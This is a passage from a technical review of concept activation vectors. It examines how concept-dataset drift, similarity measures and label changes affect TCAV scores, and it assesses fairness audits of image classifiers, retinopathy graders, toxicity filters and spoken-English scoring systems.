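| Rock | 0.926 | 0.828 | −0.024 |
| Mean of all 32 | 0.920 | 0.881 | 0.087 |

The 32 individual similarities have a mean of 0.087 and a median of 0.078. The paper's text gives the average as 0.078, so it probably reports the median. The layer has 512 numbers, and two random directions in a space of that size usually have a similarity between −0.09 and 0.09. More than half of the 32 pairs fall within that range.

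Ramaswamy and colleagues suspect that the vectors differ because the collections do, and they point to base rates, meaning how often each object appears. Dogs appear in 12.0% of Pascal images but only 0.5% of ADE20k images. However, "dog" is not among the 32 concepts, and "chair", which is, has similar base rates in the two collections (16.7% and 13.5%) but a similarity of only 0.034 between its two vectors. In theory, a different base rate also mainly changes the constant b in a logistic regression, not the weights that make up the vector.

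A better explanation may be what else the pictures show. According to the same study, bedroom photos in Pascal tend to show a person or an animal on a bed and little of the room, while those in ADE20k show whole bedrooms. A "bed" vector could therefore partly represent sleeping animals if it comes from Pascal, or wardrobes and lamps if it comes from ADE20k.

The study did not compute TCAV scores from the vectors, so it does not show how much the swap would have changed the scores. In the layer it used, the last before the logits, each vector would score exactly 0 or 1. If the gradient there pointed in a random direction, two vectors at an angle of θ degrees would get the same score with probability 1 − θ/180. A similarity of 0.087 corresponds to 85 degrees, so the scores would agree 53% of the time, close to the 50% expected by chance. But real gradients are not random. A network that recognises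 bedrooms may well respond positively to any reasonable "bed" vector, in which case the scores would agree more often.

### Reading a low cosine similarity

The experiment also lacks a baseline, such as the similarity between vectors from two halves of ADE20k. If that were only 0.1, the switch to Pascal would have made no difference. Maksudov, Curran and Mileo (2025), in *Towards generating more interpretable counterfactuals via concept vectors*, made this comparison for chest X-rays. They took activations from an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and then reconstructs it, and fitted each vector to 250 X-rays with a diagnosis and 250 without. The table gives the average similarities for atelectasis, a partial collapse of the lung, with X-rays from two collections, NIH and CheXpert.

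| | Both from NIH | Both from CheXpert | One from each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single vectors | 0.27 | 0.22 | 0.10 |
| Averages of several vectors | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.41 |

Single vectors differed greatly even within one collection, and their true average similarity may be lower than reported. Maksudov and colleagues report standard deviations of 0.24 and 0.26 for the within-collection similarities, about what ten vectors would produce if the average included each vector's similarity of 1 with itself. Without these self-similarities, the averages would be about 0.18 and 0.13, not much above the 0.10 between collections.

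Averaging cancels most of this random variation. Two averaged vectors from the same collection then almost coincide, while those from different collections are about 66 degrees apart. The study is preliminary and did not compute TCAV scores, but it suggests that a low similarity comes partly from the sampling variance that Wenkmann and Garreau analyse and partly from a real difference between the sources. Ramaswamy and colleagues fitted their vectors to thousands of images, which should reduce the variance. However, their training set would contain only about 60 positive examples of an object that appears in 1% of Pascal images.

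Another difficulty is that cosine similarity gives every direction in the layer equal weight, although activations vary much more in some directions than in others. Ying, Hase and Kriegeskorte (2026), in *Comparing Linear Probes with Mahalanobis Cosine Similarity*, propose a version that takes this into account:

weighted similarity = (v₁ᵀ Σ v₂) / √(v₁ᵀ Σ v₁ × v₂ᵀ Σ v₂)

Here Σ is the covariance matrix of the activations, which records how much each number varies and how the numbers vary together. The researchers trained probes on one text dataset, tested them on another and checked how well each kind of similarity predicted the AUROC. In a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, ordinary cosine similarity explained 72% of the variation in AUROC between six gender-classification datasets, and the weighted version explained 98%. For eight general language tasks, the figures were 6% and 94%. *The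 Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026), which first reported the pattern, explains that activations in its language model have 8,192 numbers but vary mainly along fewer than 100 directions, so a difference between two vectors in the remaining directions hardly affects how they classify.

Two vectors with a low cosine similarity can therefore detect a concept equally well, but they may give different TCAV scores. Suppose neuron 1 varies with a standard deviation of 10 and neuron 2 varies independently with a standard deviation of 0.1. The vectors (1, 3) and (1, −3) have a cosine similarity of −0.8 but a weighted similarity of 0.998, since neuron 2 varies too little to affect the classification. If an input has the gradient (1, 1), its sensitivity is 4 along the first vector and −2 along the second (before the vectors are scaled to length 1). The sensitivities differ because the gradient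 can be large even for a neuron that hardly varies. Neither kind of similarity can replace a direct comparison of the scores.

### Concepts that are harder to learn than the classes

Ramaswamy and colleagues also questioned an assumption behind many concept explanations. Explaining the prediction "bathroom" by the concept "toilet" suggests that the network detects the toilet and infers the room from it, which is unlikely if toilets are harder to detect than bathrooms.

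To test the assumption, they trained linear classifiers for objects, textures and other concepts on the features of a ResNet18. They measured average precision, which is high if a classifier ranks the true examples above almost all others, and adjusted it as if each concept and scene appeared in one in every 365 images. The median was 7.6% for concepts and 37.5% for scenes. In a collection of bird photos, it was 2.3% for concepts and 65.9% for species. An existing method for explaining scene classifiers described "bathroom", which scored 43.3%, in terms of toilets (39.9%), showers (18.8%), countertops (12.6%), bathtubs (11.1%) and screen doors (9.6%).

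Such low figures are compatible with a high AUROC. A classifier with an AUROC of 0.9 might accept 80% of the images that contain the concept and 17% of those that don't. If one image in 365 contains the concept, only about 1% of the images the classifier accepts will contain it. An auditor who takes an AUROC of 0.9 to mean that the vector has captured the concept can therefore be far too confident when the concept is rare.

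The comparison somewhat favors scenes, because their figures come from a network trained on those scenes, whereas each concept was learned by a linear classifier on fixed features, sometimes from little more than ten positive examples. The network could also represent a concept in a form that a linear classifier cannot detect. The result is therefore better evidence about concept vectors than about what networks represent.

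Concepts that are hard to learn are probably also less stable when an auditor replaces the examples. A classifier that cannot detect a concept directly will rely more on the other things that appear with it in the pictures, which differ between collections. Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend using only concepts that are easier to learn than the class under test. An auditor who has to test for a particular concept, such as ethnicity, can't always follow this advice.

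### Changing only the comparison examples

The swap between ADE20k and Pascal changed both sets of examples. The melanoma experiment in *Explaining Explainability* changes only the comparison set. Experts had labelled skin photos for twelve clinical concepts, with streaks, for example, labelled "regular", "irregular" or "absent". The researchers took 70 photos per concept and fitted 30 vectors, first against random images and then against images with the label "absent".

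With random comparison images, the classifiers for the clinical concepts were only 50 to 65% accurate, where guessing gives 50%. With "absent" images, they were 60 to 75% accurate. For three possible confounders (rulers, dark corners and dark borders), accuracy was 80 to 90%. According to the study, accuracy was higher for the confounders because they are visually simple.

The comparison set also changes the question that a vector answers. Suppose that, among the random images, a share p shows regular streaks, a share r shows none and the rest show irregular ones. With the difference of averages, the vector for irregular streaks is

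mean(irregular) − mean(random) = p × [mean(irregular) − mean(regular)] + r × [mean(irregular) − mean(absent)]

The vector for irregular streaks, when trained against random images, mixes two contrasts: irregular streaks against regular ones, and irregular streaks against none. The mixture can change if the auditor draws the random images from a new clinic where streaks are more common. If the comparison set is "absent" images instead, the vector contrasts irregular streaks only with no streaks. It then partly represents streaks of any kind, as does the vector for regular streaks.

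This may explain a result that the researchers found suspicious. With "absent" comparison images, vectors for opposite concepts were often more similar to each other than to any others. For example, the vector for regular vascular structures had a similarity of 0.11 with the vector for irregular ones and zero or negative similarity with all the rest. The pattern disappeared with random comparison images. The researchers suggest that the shared comparison set caused the similarity and conclude that the vectors do not represent the concepts they are named after. Under the formula above, the vectors may instead correctly measure whether the structure is present at all. A relative CAV, which compares irregular and regular structures directly, would be a better test of whether the model distinguishes them.

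The TCAV scores, however, did not differ noticeably between the two comparison sets. They were high for the irregular and atypical features, as a dermatologist would expect. These results do not prove that the scores are sound, because the researchers rejected both sets of clinical vectors. A score that stays the same when the comparison set changes may be robust, or both versions of the vector may share a fault.

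In the same study, the researchers improved the confounder vectors by altering the existing examples. The vector for dark borders depended mostly on the top edge of the picture, which suggests that too many of the examples had borders there. The researchers flipped the photos at random, horizontally and vertically, and refitted the vectors. Accuracy rose for all three confounders, and their scores became significant in more layers. The model had not changed, so an auditor who added this step between two audits could easily mistake the newly significant scores for a new sensitivity to dark borders.

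### A form of abuse that older data lacked

Concept examples can also become outdated. An auditor who collected "abusive" messages in 2018 would have had no examples of the racism that spread with COVID-19, which included new words such as "chinavirus" and messages that make sense only to someone who knows about the pandemic. Nejadgholi, Fraser and Kiritchenko (2022), in *Improving Generalizability in Implicitly Abusive Language Detection with Concept Activation Vectors*, studied how classifiers trained on older data respond to this kind of abuse.

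The researchers used four datasets. One contains Wikipedia comments and another contains tweets, both from before the pandemic and labelled for general abuse. The other two, East-Asian Prejudice and COVID-HATE, contain tweets about the pandemic. These two share 50 of the 100 most frequent words in their abusive messages, and about a third of the shared words relate to COVID-19. But the researchers found that 85% of the abusive messages in COVID-HATE were explicit, with insults or profanity, compared with 8% of those they checked in East-Asian Prejudice.

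A classifier trained on the Wikipedia comments separated abusive from other messages with an AUROC of 0.74 on COVID-HATE but only 0.64 on East-Asian Prejudice, where most of the abuse is implicit. A classifier trained on East-Asian Prejudice reached 0.94 on new tweets from the same dataset.

To explain the gap, Nejadgholi and colleagues computed TCAV scores using 100 messages for each concept. For implicit anti-Asian abuse, they collected two sets of messages, one from each pandemic dataset. The table shows the average scores for three of their classifiers.

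| Training data of the classifier | Explicit anti-Asian abuse | Implicit, from East-Asian Prejudice | Implicit, from COVID-HATE | General hate from before the pandemic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia comments | 0.96 | 0.00 | 0.32 | 0.75 |
| Tweets from before the pandemic | 0.92 | 0.00 | 0.19 | 0.60 |
| East-Asian Prejudice | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.70 | 0.00 |

The two columns for implicit abuse use concept examples from different sources to test the same models. The new source raises the Wikipedia classifier's score from 0.00 to 0.32 and lowers the score of the classifier trained on East-Asian Prejudice from 0.87 to 0.70. Two auditors could therefore test the same model for "implicit anti-Asian abuse" and report scores that differ by as much as 0.32.

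The bottom row shows how out-of-date examples can change the result. The classifier appears completely insensitive to hate when tested with hateful tweets from before the pandemic, but highly sensitive to it when tested with tweets from the pandemic. The older tweets target other groups, so the two sets differ in subject as well as age, though both could be called "hate".

These scores are not directly comparable with ordinary TCAV scores, because Nejadgholi and colleagues used no comparison examples. Each vector is the average activation of five messages drawn from the 100. It equals m + d, where m is the average activation of ordinary tweets and d is the difference between the concept's messages and ordinary tweets. The sensitivity is then the gradient times m plus the gradient times d. Random tweets, for which d is close to zero, scored 0.00 in every classifier, so the gradient times m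 must be negative for almost every input. A concept scores above 0 only if the gradient times d is large enough to outweigh this negative term. The neutral score is therefore 0 instead of 0.5, and implicit abuse could have a weak positive effect and still score 0.00.

The researchers conclude that the older classifiers are sensitive only to explicit abuse. The score of 0.32 fits this conclusion less well than the scores of zero do, although the researchers did not find it significantly different from the score for random tweets. The score varied widely between vectors, with a standard deviation of 0.44. A t-test that treated all 1,000 vectors as independent would give t ≈ 23, but the vectors reuse the same 100 messages. Dividing those messages into twenty separate groups of five would give t ≈ 3, which is not significant at the study's strict threshold of 0.001.

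Nejadgholi and colleagues also used the dependence on examples to measure how explicit a new message is. They averaged the message with two explicitly abusive ones and computed the score of the resulting vector. The score stays close to 1 if the message is explicit and drops if it is implicit. They then added the 3,000 lowest-scoring tweets from East-Asian Prejudice to the Wikipedia classifier's training data. This raised the AUROC on that dataset from 0.64 to 0.81, while adding all 16,000 training tweets raised it to 0.72. The method works because one example in three can change the score, which is also a reason not to rely on vectors from a handful of examples.

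### Labels that change over time

"Concept dataset drift" also includes changes in the labels and in what the examples represent. The COVID-19 study compares sources and periods, but neither it nor the image studies above track one concept dataset through successive versions, so they don't estimate how quickly a vector goes out of date.

The difference of averages at least shows which changes matter. Suppose a share e of the images labelled "female" show men, a share f of those labelled "male" show women, and both kinds of mistake are random. Then

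difference with mistakes = (1 − e − f) × correct difference

With e = f = 0.1, the vector is 20% shorter but points in the same direction, so the TCAV score does not change, except that sampling noise affects a shorter vector more. If reviewers later correct these mistakes, the score should stay about the same.

Systematic label changes, by contrast, can change the vector's direction. Suppose a form offers two ethnic categories and later adds "mixed". The people who move to the new category are not a random sample of the old ones, so the average activation of the remaining group shifts, which turns the vector. Similarly, if reviewers mislabelled mainly women with short hair, correcting those labels makes a "female" vector depend less on hair length. Knowing which labels changed is therefore more informative than knowing how many did.

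### Remedies and the evidence for them

Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend choosing concept examples that resemble the model's training data. They did not test whether this makes vectors more stable, but they did measure the resemblance. For each collection, they replaced the scene classifier's last layer with a new one trained on that collection to reproduce the classifier's original predictions. The new layer matched 75.7% of the predictions on ADE20k and 63.7% on Pascal, so ADE20k appears closer to the training data. The figure was 89.3% for the bird collection, where the concept images and the training images came from the same source.

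Matching the concept examples to the training data has a drawback for audits of sensitive concepts. If most women in the training data wear aprons, the vector from a matched set of "female" photos will partly represent aprons. A better set matches the training data in image quality, framing and setting, but balances clothing and occupation between the groups.

Using several independent sources avoids dependence on the peculiarities of one. Maksudov and colleagues found some benefit from averaging vectors within a source. They used the vectors to mark where a disease appears in an X-ray and compared the result with doctors' markings. For an enlarged heart, averaging raised the overlap from 0.26 to 0.36 with NIH vectors and from 0.14 to 0.22 with CheXpert vectors. For fluid around the lungs, the NIH vectors did slightly worse after averaging. Averaging across sources is riskier because if two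 sources give vectors 66 degrees apart, the average is 33 degrees from each and may not be closer to the concept. Computing and reporting a separate score for each source is safer. If the scores for one model range from 0.00 to 0.32, as in the study of abuse, a change of 0.2 between two audits that used different sources is not evidence that the model changed.

Held-out tests are most useful when the test examples come from a source that the auditor did not use for fitting. Accuracy within one collection can mislead, so Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues propose additional checks, such as whether the vector identifies the part of the image that contains the object and whether it still works when the image is altered. A new source is a harder test, but vectors can pass it. *Probing Visual Concepts in Lightweight Vision-Language Models for Automated Driving* (2026) trained probes on simulated traffic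 scenes and tested them on real photographs, where in most cases the probes detected the presence and number of pedestrians very well.

Keeping every version of a concept dataset makes it possible to run both old and new examples through both the old and the new model. This argument rests mainly on logic, but there is also some evidence about what each version should contain. Nejadgholi and colleagues first tried the standard method, a linear classifier that separates concept texts from random ones. The choice of random texts affected the results so much that the researchers could not reproduce them. Each version should therefore include the comparison examples as well as the concept examples, the labels and the labeling instructions.

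Software settings also affect the concept vector. In the experiment by Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues, a flat boundary could perfectly separate the training examples for each of the 148 concepts. In that situation, logistic regression without a penalty on large weights has no single best solution, so the result depends on the algorithm used to fit it. The researchers found that Adam, a popular algorithm, gave significantly different vectors from the standard choice, so two auditors with identical examples could get different vectors.

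Anyone who can alter the concept examples can alter the vector and the score, so an auditor should also control who can edit the examples and check that the stored files have not changed.

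## Audits of classifiers for gender, race, toxicity and other concepts

Researchers have used CAVs to audit image classifiers, a model that grades eye disease, toxicity filters and automated speaking tests. They didn't build a known rule into most of these models, so they don't know what the correct scores are. How much we can trust the findings therefore depends on evidence from outside the method, such as the model's known errors or its outputs on specially written test inputs.

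### Gender and race in image classifiers

Kim and colleagues tested GoogLeNet and Inception V3, two networks that sort photos into everyday categories. Neither network has categories for gender or race, but the TCAV scores suggested that they were sensitive to both. The concept "female" was highly relevant to the class "apron". For the class "ping-pong ball", the researchers tested the concepts African, Caucasian, East Asian and Latino and found a link with one of them.

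Kim and colleagues took the concept examples from existing image collections and an image search, but do not state how many they used for gender or race. Stock and Cisse noticed the ping-pong link in 2017 without measuring it, which gives that result some outside support. One check on the apron result, which has no outside support, would be to compare the network's accuracy on photos of men in aprons with its accuracy on photos of women in aprons.

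The gender examples are a likely weak point. Kim and colleagues recommend Labeled Faces in the Wild, a collection of portraits, as a ready source for fairness tests. Tong and Kagal (2020), in *Investigating Bias in Image Classification using Model Explanations*, tried it on networks that classify people by occupation or sport. It worked poorly because the portraits show only heads, while the networks' photos show whole bodies. They switched to 100 web photos each of men and women. Most of the people in these photos were white, so the vectors partly measured race, and the gender concepts scored higher for volleyball players as a result. The apron score for a "female" vector could reflect race in the same way.

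### Diabetic retinopathy

Diabetic retinopathy is damage to the retina caused by diabetes. Doctors grade it from 0 (none) to 4 (most severe) by looking for particular signs in a photo of the back of the eye. The signs for each grade are written down, so the TCAV scores can be compared with an outside standard.

Kim and colleagues tested a network that predicts the grade and discussed the results with a doctor. The grade 4 scores were high for the signs that doctors use. *A Survey of Explainable AI* (2023) lists these signs as laser scars, two kinds of bleeding, and new blood vessels with scar tissue. The score was low for venous beading, which is not a sign of grade 4.

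For grade 1, the scores only partly matched the doctor's criteria. Microaneurysms, a sign of grade 1, scored high, but so did aneurysms labelled HMA, which are more typical of grade 2. Kim and colleagues consider this consistent with the network's errors, since it often misclassified grade 1 as grade 2. The doctor said she would like to tell the model to give HMA less importance for grade 1.

The error is weaker support for the score than it seems. A high HMA score for grade 1 means that a step towards HMA raises the grade 1 logit. That alone would make the network choose grade 1 more often, which is the opposite of the observed error. The two findings are consistent if the same step raises the grade 2 logit even more, but the researchers do not report this comparison.

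Storås and Sundgaard (2024), in *Looking into Concept Explanation Methods for Diabetic Retinopathy Classification*, ran a similar test on a different network, a DenseNet-121 that graded 81% of test images correctly. For each of six signs, they used 45 images with the sign and 20 comparison sets, each with 45 images without it. They balanced the other signs between the images with and without it, so that a vector for one sign would not also represent the others. They computed scores over 50 images per grade.

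Microaneurysms had the highest score for grade 1, which matches the criteria. Abnormal small vessels inside the retina had the highest score for grade 2, although doctors mainly associate them with grade 3. Either the network relies on the wrong sign or the vector represents something else, and we cannot determine which from the scores. Cropping the concept images to the area around the sign made no significant difference.

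### Sentiment in a toxicity filter

In *Towards Procedural Fairness*, Nejadgholi, Balkır and colleagues (2022) audited a language model that labels online comments as toxic, insulting, threatening and so on. Its developers had trained it on more than 1.8 million comments and tried to reduce its bias against comments that mention groups such as Muslims or gay people. The researchers asked whether the model uses sentiment the same way for every group.

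The researchers sorted adjectives into five levels, from very negative to very positive, with 100 adjectives per level, and put each one into the sentence "They are ___." Short artificial sentences avoid much of the unwanted content found in collected examples. Each level had 100 vectors, and each vector was the average activation of 50 sentences. As in the study of COVID-related racism, they used no comparison examples, so the neutral score is 0 instead of 0.5.

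The average score for the label "toxic" over 1,000 random tweets was 0.87 for very negative sentences, 0.47 for negative ones and 0 for the other three levels. Sentences with swear words scored 0.88, and random tweets scored 0, as the researchers had expected.

They also checked the result without vectors, by adding the sentences to random tweets and recording the change in the model's output. Very negative sentences raised the probability of "toxic" by 0.22 on average, and negative ones by 0.12. Sentences at the other sentiment levels raised it by at most 0.01. This is good evidence that the model uses negative sentiment.

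The next step was to replace "They" with the name of a group. The table shows the average scores for the label "toxic".

| Subject of the sentence | Very negative | Negative | Neutral | Very positive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| These people | 0.93 | 0.83 | 0 | 0 |
| Women | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.24 | 0 |
| Trans people | 0.97 | 0.93 | 0.78 | 0 |
| Immigrants | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.86 | 0 |
| Muslims | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.57 |
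| Black people | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.92 |
| Gay people | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.93 |
| Disabled people | 0.41 | 0.01 | 0 | 0 |

For "Black people" and "gay people", even sentences with words such as "wonderful" scored above 0.9. Nejadgholi and colleagues conclude that the group's name outweighs the sentiment. But the model hardly responded to negative sentences about "disabled people", so it may miss abuse aimed at them.

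The researchers report the check with added sentences only for "They are ___", not for the named groups. The claim that praise for Black people makes the model rate a comment as more toxic is therefore based on the TCAV scores, although anyone with access to the model could test it in minutes. The study also used only one sentence pattern and covers comments about a group, not comments by its members.

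### When a classifier treats a concept as sufficient for abuse

A classifier treats negative emotion as sufficient for abuse if it labels every text with negative emotion words as abusive. Such a classifier would flag "You have to stop calling immigrants disgusting" as well as "Immigrants are disgusting".

Nejadgholi and colleagues (2023) tested three classifiers for this fault: Civil Comments, Jigsaw and TweetEval, each named after its training data. They first used a challenge set of 280 sentences that all contain the concept, half of them hateful and half not. They measured accuracy at every possible threshold for calling a text abusive, then subtracted the average from 1. A classifier that separates the two halves perfectly at every threshold gets 0, and one that gives both halves the same range of probabilities gets 0.5.

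They then tested whether TCAV scores would lead to the same conclusions without a challenge set. For the concept examples, they combined seven protected groups with 368 words for anger or disgust, and each vector separated 50 of these sentences from 200 random tweets. The ordinary TCAV score was 1 for both Jigsaw and TweetEval, but TCAV_mag, which adds up the positive sensitivities, distinguished between them. The researchers repeated both tests for four separate emotions. The new challenge sentences were about groups such as doctors and teachers, while the concept examples named no group and took the form "They are ___."

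| Concept | Challenge set: Civil | Jigsaw | TweetEval | TCAV_mag: Civil | Jigsaw | TweetEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anger or disgust, protected groups | 0.41 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.15 |
| Disgust | 0.13 | 0.08 | 0.36 | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.20 |
| Anger | 0.35 | 0.28 | 0.36 | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.17 |
| Sadness | 0.19 | 0.14 | 0.35 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.11 |
| Fear | 0.25 | 0.22 | 0.35 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.13 |

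TweetEval ranks worst of the three in every row under both methods. Nejadgholi and colleagues conclude that the TCAV measures give similar insights to the challenge set, and they prefer the TCAV measures because these require less manual work.

TCAV_mag and the challenge sets agree on little else. Civil does worse than Jigsaw on the challenge sets for all four emotions, but TCAV_mag ranks them in the opposite order. Within both Civil and Jigsaw, disgust has the highest TCAV_mag of the four emotions but causes the fewest problems on the challenge set. This can happen because TCAV_mag measures how strongly the classifier responds to a concept, not whether the context can outweigh that response. On this evidence, TCAV_mag can identify an extreme case, but ranking the others still requires a challenge set.

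### First language, gender and proficiency in speaking tests

*Bias Analysis of L2 Speaking Assessment Systems Using Concept Activation Vectors* (Labroo, Qian and Knill, 2026) audited two systems that mark spoken English tests from 0 to 6. One is based on BERT and receives a transcript of the answers. The other is based on the speech recognition model Whisper and also receives the audio. The concept examples were the 1,657 speakers in the training data, divided by gender, age, first language or proficiency. For example, the paper compared 135 Dutch speakers with the other 1,522.

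Labroo and colleagues apply a rule with two conditions. A concept that should be irrelevant to the score indicates potential bias only if

- a linear classifier can detect it from the activations, and
- its vector is aligned with the direction in which the score changes.

Their measure of alignment is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between the vector and the gradient of the score, averaged over speakers. A value of 1 means the two are at right angles, so a step towards the concept does not change the score. The step raises the score if the value is below 1 and lowers it if the value is above 1. The rule has no fixed cut-off for alignment, but the researchers call a vector weak if its accuracy is below 60%, where guessing gives 50%.

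The table shows the results for BERT's last hidden layer and for the layer that feeds Whisper's scoring part. The score gap is the average mark of speakers with the attribute minus the average mark of the rest.

| Concept | Score gap | BERT: accuracy | BERT: alignment | Whisper: accuracy | Whisper: alignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proficiency of A2 or higher | 2.51 | 87% | 0.46 | 92% | 0.83 |
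| Female | 0.00 | 52% | 1.11 | 85% | 1.02 |
| Aged 30 or under | −0.17 | 54% | 1.06 | 75% | 1.01 |
| Dutch speaker | 0.82 | 66% | 0.52 | 89% | 0.96 |
| Gujarati speaker | −0.45 | 66% | 1.10 | 89% | 1.00 |

Proficiency (A2 is the second-lowest of six levels on a European scale) meets both conditions of the rule in both systems, as it should, because the test is meant to measure proficiency. Gender fails the rule in both systems, but for different reasons. The classifier can hardly detect gender in BERT, while in Whisper it detects gender well but the vector is almost at right angles to the gradient.

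Dutch meets both conditions in BERT. Human examiners also gave Dutch speakers higher marks, by 0.82 on average, so a vector that separates them from everyone else will partly represent good English. Labroo and colleagues say that the first-language results reflect this imbalance and do not call them unfair. An auditor could distinguish bias in favour of Dutch speakers from sensitivity to good English by comparing Dutch speakers with others who received the same marks from examiners.

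The study's comparison of BERT and Whisper is less certain because it measures accuracy on the same speakers used to fit the vectors. Whisper's layer has 2,048 numbers per speaker, which is more than the number of speakers, so its higher accuracies may partly reflect the layer's size, though a penalty on large weights limits this effect.

Alignment also tends to be closer to 1 in larger layers, because the cosine between a random direction and the gradient has a standard deviation of 1/√d in a layer with d numbers. That is about 0.22 in BERT's layer, which has 20 numbers, and 0.02 in Whisper's. BERT's 1.11 for gender is thus only half a standard deviation from 1, while Whisper's 0.96 for Dutch is almost two. Whisper's values being closer to 1 therefore doesn't show that it is fairer.

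The result also depends on how the analyst finds the vector. Labroo and colleagues fitted the Dutch vector in a sparse version of BERT's layer, in which few numbers are active at once, and then translated it back. The alignment rose from 0.52 to 0.92. They conclude that the sparse version weakens the signal an auditor looks for.

A second set of speaking tests, with 3,068 training speakers, gave similar results for proficiency. It did not record gender, so the researchers inferred it from the voice, and Whisper's alignment was again 1.02. The best outside evidence comes from earlier work that Labroo and colleagues build on, in which researchers deliberately introduced a first-language bias into an older marking system and CAVs detected it.

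Some published TCAV scores measure what a model encodes without measuring whether its output is sensitive to the concept. Gebhardt, Kuhle and Bektur (2025), in *Beyond Genre*, tested whether four music models link genres to the singer's gender or language. The models had no output to compute a gradient from, so they defined the score as the share of a genre's tracks that fall on the concept side of the boundary. In MERT, one of the models, the score for "female vocals" was well below 0.5 for metal and hip-hop, even though the tracks were balanced by gender. This result does not show that a recommendation system built on MERT would treat female singers worse.

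### Sensitivity and unequal outcomes

The main objection to these audits is that a classifier can be sensitive to a protected characteristic without producing unequal outcomes, let alone discriminating unlawfully. Sensitivity describes the response to a very small step, which may never change a decision and whose effect other features of the input may cancel. Whether an unequal outcome is unlawful also depends on facts that TCAV scores don't measure, such as whether the organisation has a good reason for it.

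Tong and Kagal trained five versions of AlexNet, an older image network, to distinguish doctors from nurses, varying the share of male doctors and female nurses in the training photos. They trained only the last layers, so the same concept vectors were valid for all five networks and any change in the TCAV scores came from the model. The table compares the gap in accuracy between men and women with the gap between the TCAV scores for "men" and "women", both in percentage points.

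| Male share of doctors and female share of nurses in training | Accuracy gap | TCAV gap |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 19.4 | 44.0 |
| 75% | 3.7 | 37.5 |
| 50% | 2.0 | 6.5 |
| 25% | 9.2 | 32.5 |
| 0% | 25.9 | 34.5 |

The TCAV gap clearly distinguishes the balanced network from the other four, but it is a poor predictor of the accuracy gap. The network with an accuracy gap of 3.7 has a larger TCAV gap than the one with an accuracy gap of 25.9. The mismatch may be worse than the table shows, because the accuracies reported in the same paper give a gap of 4.0 for the balanced network, not 2.0.

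The problem may arise partly because each score covers only one logit. In the first network, "men" scored 98% for "nurse", although every nurse in the training photos was a woman. A step towards "men" could raise both logits but raise the doctor logit more. The difference between the two logits might therefore track the accuracy gap better than the separate scores do, but the study did not test this.

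A sensitivity score can reveal a dependence that outcome statistics miss. Suppose a hiring model subtracts 0.5 from the logit of every woman. If this year's female applicants are better qualified by enough to exactly offset this, the model invites men and women at the same rate, and comparing the rates reveals no difference. A good "female" vector would still give a score of 0 for "invite", because a step towards "female" lowers the logit for every applicant. The dependence would appear in the invitation rates once the mix of applicants changed.

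An auditor could also find this penalty by comparing men and women with equal qualifications. Kwako, Wan and colleagues (2023) take a similar approach to speaking tests, looking for gender and first-language bias in the scores without examining the model's activations. This approach works only if the auditor has a trustworthy measure of ability, which is often missing in hiring.

Conversely, a model that penalises employment gaps and ignores gender will invite fewer women if women have more gaps. If the "female" vector represents only gender, the model's sensitivity to it is zero, and the disparity appears only in the outcome statistics.

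Experiments also support the reply. In *White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors*, Cyberey, Ji and Evans (2026) audited language models in four simulated decisions: court trials, credit scoring, college admissions and medical diagnosis. The standard test changes words such as "he" and "she" in the input and compares the decisions. Cyberey and colleagues instead removed these words, shifted the model's activations along a vector for gender or another protected attribute, and recorded how the decisions changed. They consistently found substantial dependence on protected attributes, even where the standard test suggested little or none. They also found bias that the standard test had missed by changing the input text in a different way, which supports the finding without relying on the vectors.

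These decisions were simulated, and Cyberey and colleagues compared their method with tests on altered texts, not with outcomes for real applicants. Their method shifts the activations by a measurable amount and observes the decision, so it gives stronger evidence than the sign of a gradient. The audit of the toxicity filter is closer to TCAV. The filter's developers had optimised it for a measure of bias in its outputs, but the audit still found large differences in how it responds to different groups.

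### Limits of case studies without a known answer

Scores may match expectations even when the vectors don't represent the intended concepts. In the study by Storås and Sundgaard, more of the signs had high scores at higher grades of retinopathy, as a doctor would expect. But damage to the retina tends to accumulate, so vectors that all represented "a badly damaged eye" could produce much the same pattern. Distinguishing between these explanations would require testing the method on a model known to use one sign and ignore the others.

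Audit results are hard to interpret, whether or not they are unexpected. Whisper's alignment of 1.02 for gender is consistent with a system that ignores gender, but also with one that uses gender in a form that a single direction doesn't capture. Nejadgholi and colleagues warn that a model with the expected sensitivities is not necessarily fair.

Case studies also don't show how often TCAV is wrong. We would need models known not to use a concept to estimate its rate of false alarms, and models known to have a bias to estimate how often it misses one. Kim and colleagues tested the ping-pong class after others had reported a link with race, so their success there is weak evidence of how well TCAV would do on classes nobody suspects.

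Disabling parts of a model can help show whether they contribute to a bias. *Locating Demographic Bias at the Attention-Head Level in CLIP's Vision Encoder* (2026) used CAVs, among other tools, to look for the source of gender and age bias when CLIP, a model trained on images and text, assigned people in photos to 42 professions. The method identified four attention heads, small components that combine information from different parts of the image. Disabling them reduced a measure of gender bias from 0.381 to 0.362 and slightly improved accuracy, while disabling randomly chosen heads from the same layers did not have this effect. The four heads therefore contribute to the bias, but about 95% of it remained without them. For age, disabling the heads the method identified had weaker and less consistent effects.

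## Measurements in language models that generate text

A toxicity filter returns a fixed set of scores, while a language model such as Llama writes text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. The language model has a logit for each token that could come next, but none for a verdict or a credit rating. To use concept vectors with such a model, an analyst has to decide which activation to read, which output to measure and what the concept examples should look like.

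### Tokens, outputs and concept examples

Each layer produces one activation per token, so a sentence of 20 tokens gives 20 activations in every layer. In the models discussed here, an activation depends only on its own token and the ones before it. In "The nurse said she was tired", the activation at "nurse" cannot reflect the word "she". Analysts therefore often use the last token, whose activation can depend on the whole text. Mean pooling instead averages the activations of all tokens, and max pooling takes each neuron's highest value across all tokens.

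To measure a decision, the analyst can word the prompt so that the next token is the answer, and then compare the probabilities of two tokens:

P(Yes) / (P(Yes) + P(No)) = 1 / (1 + e^−(z_Yes − z_No))

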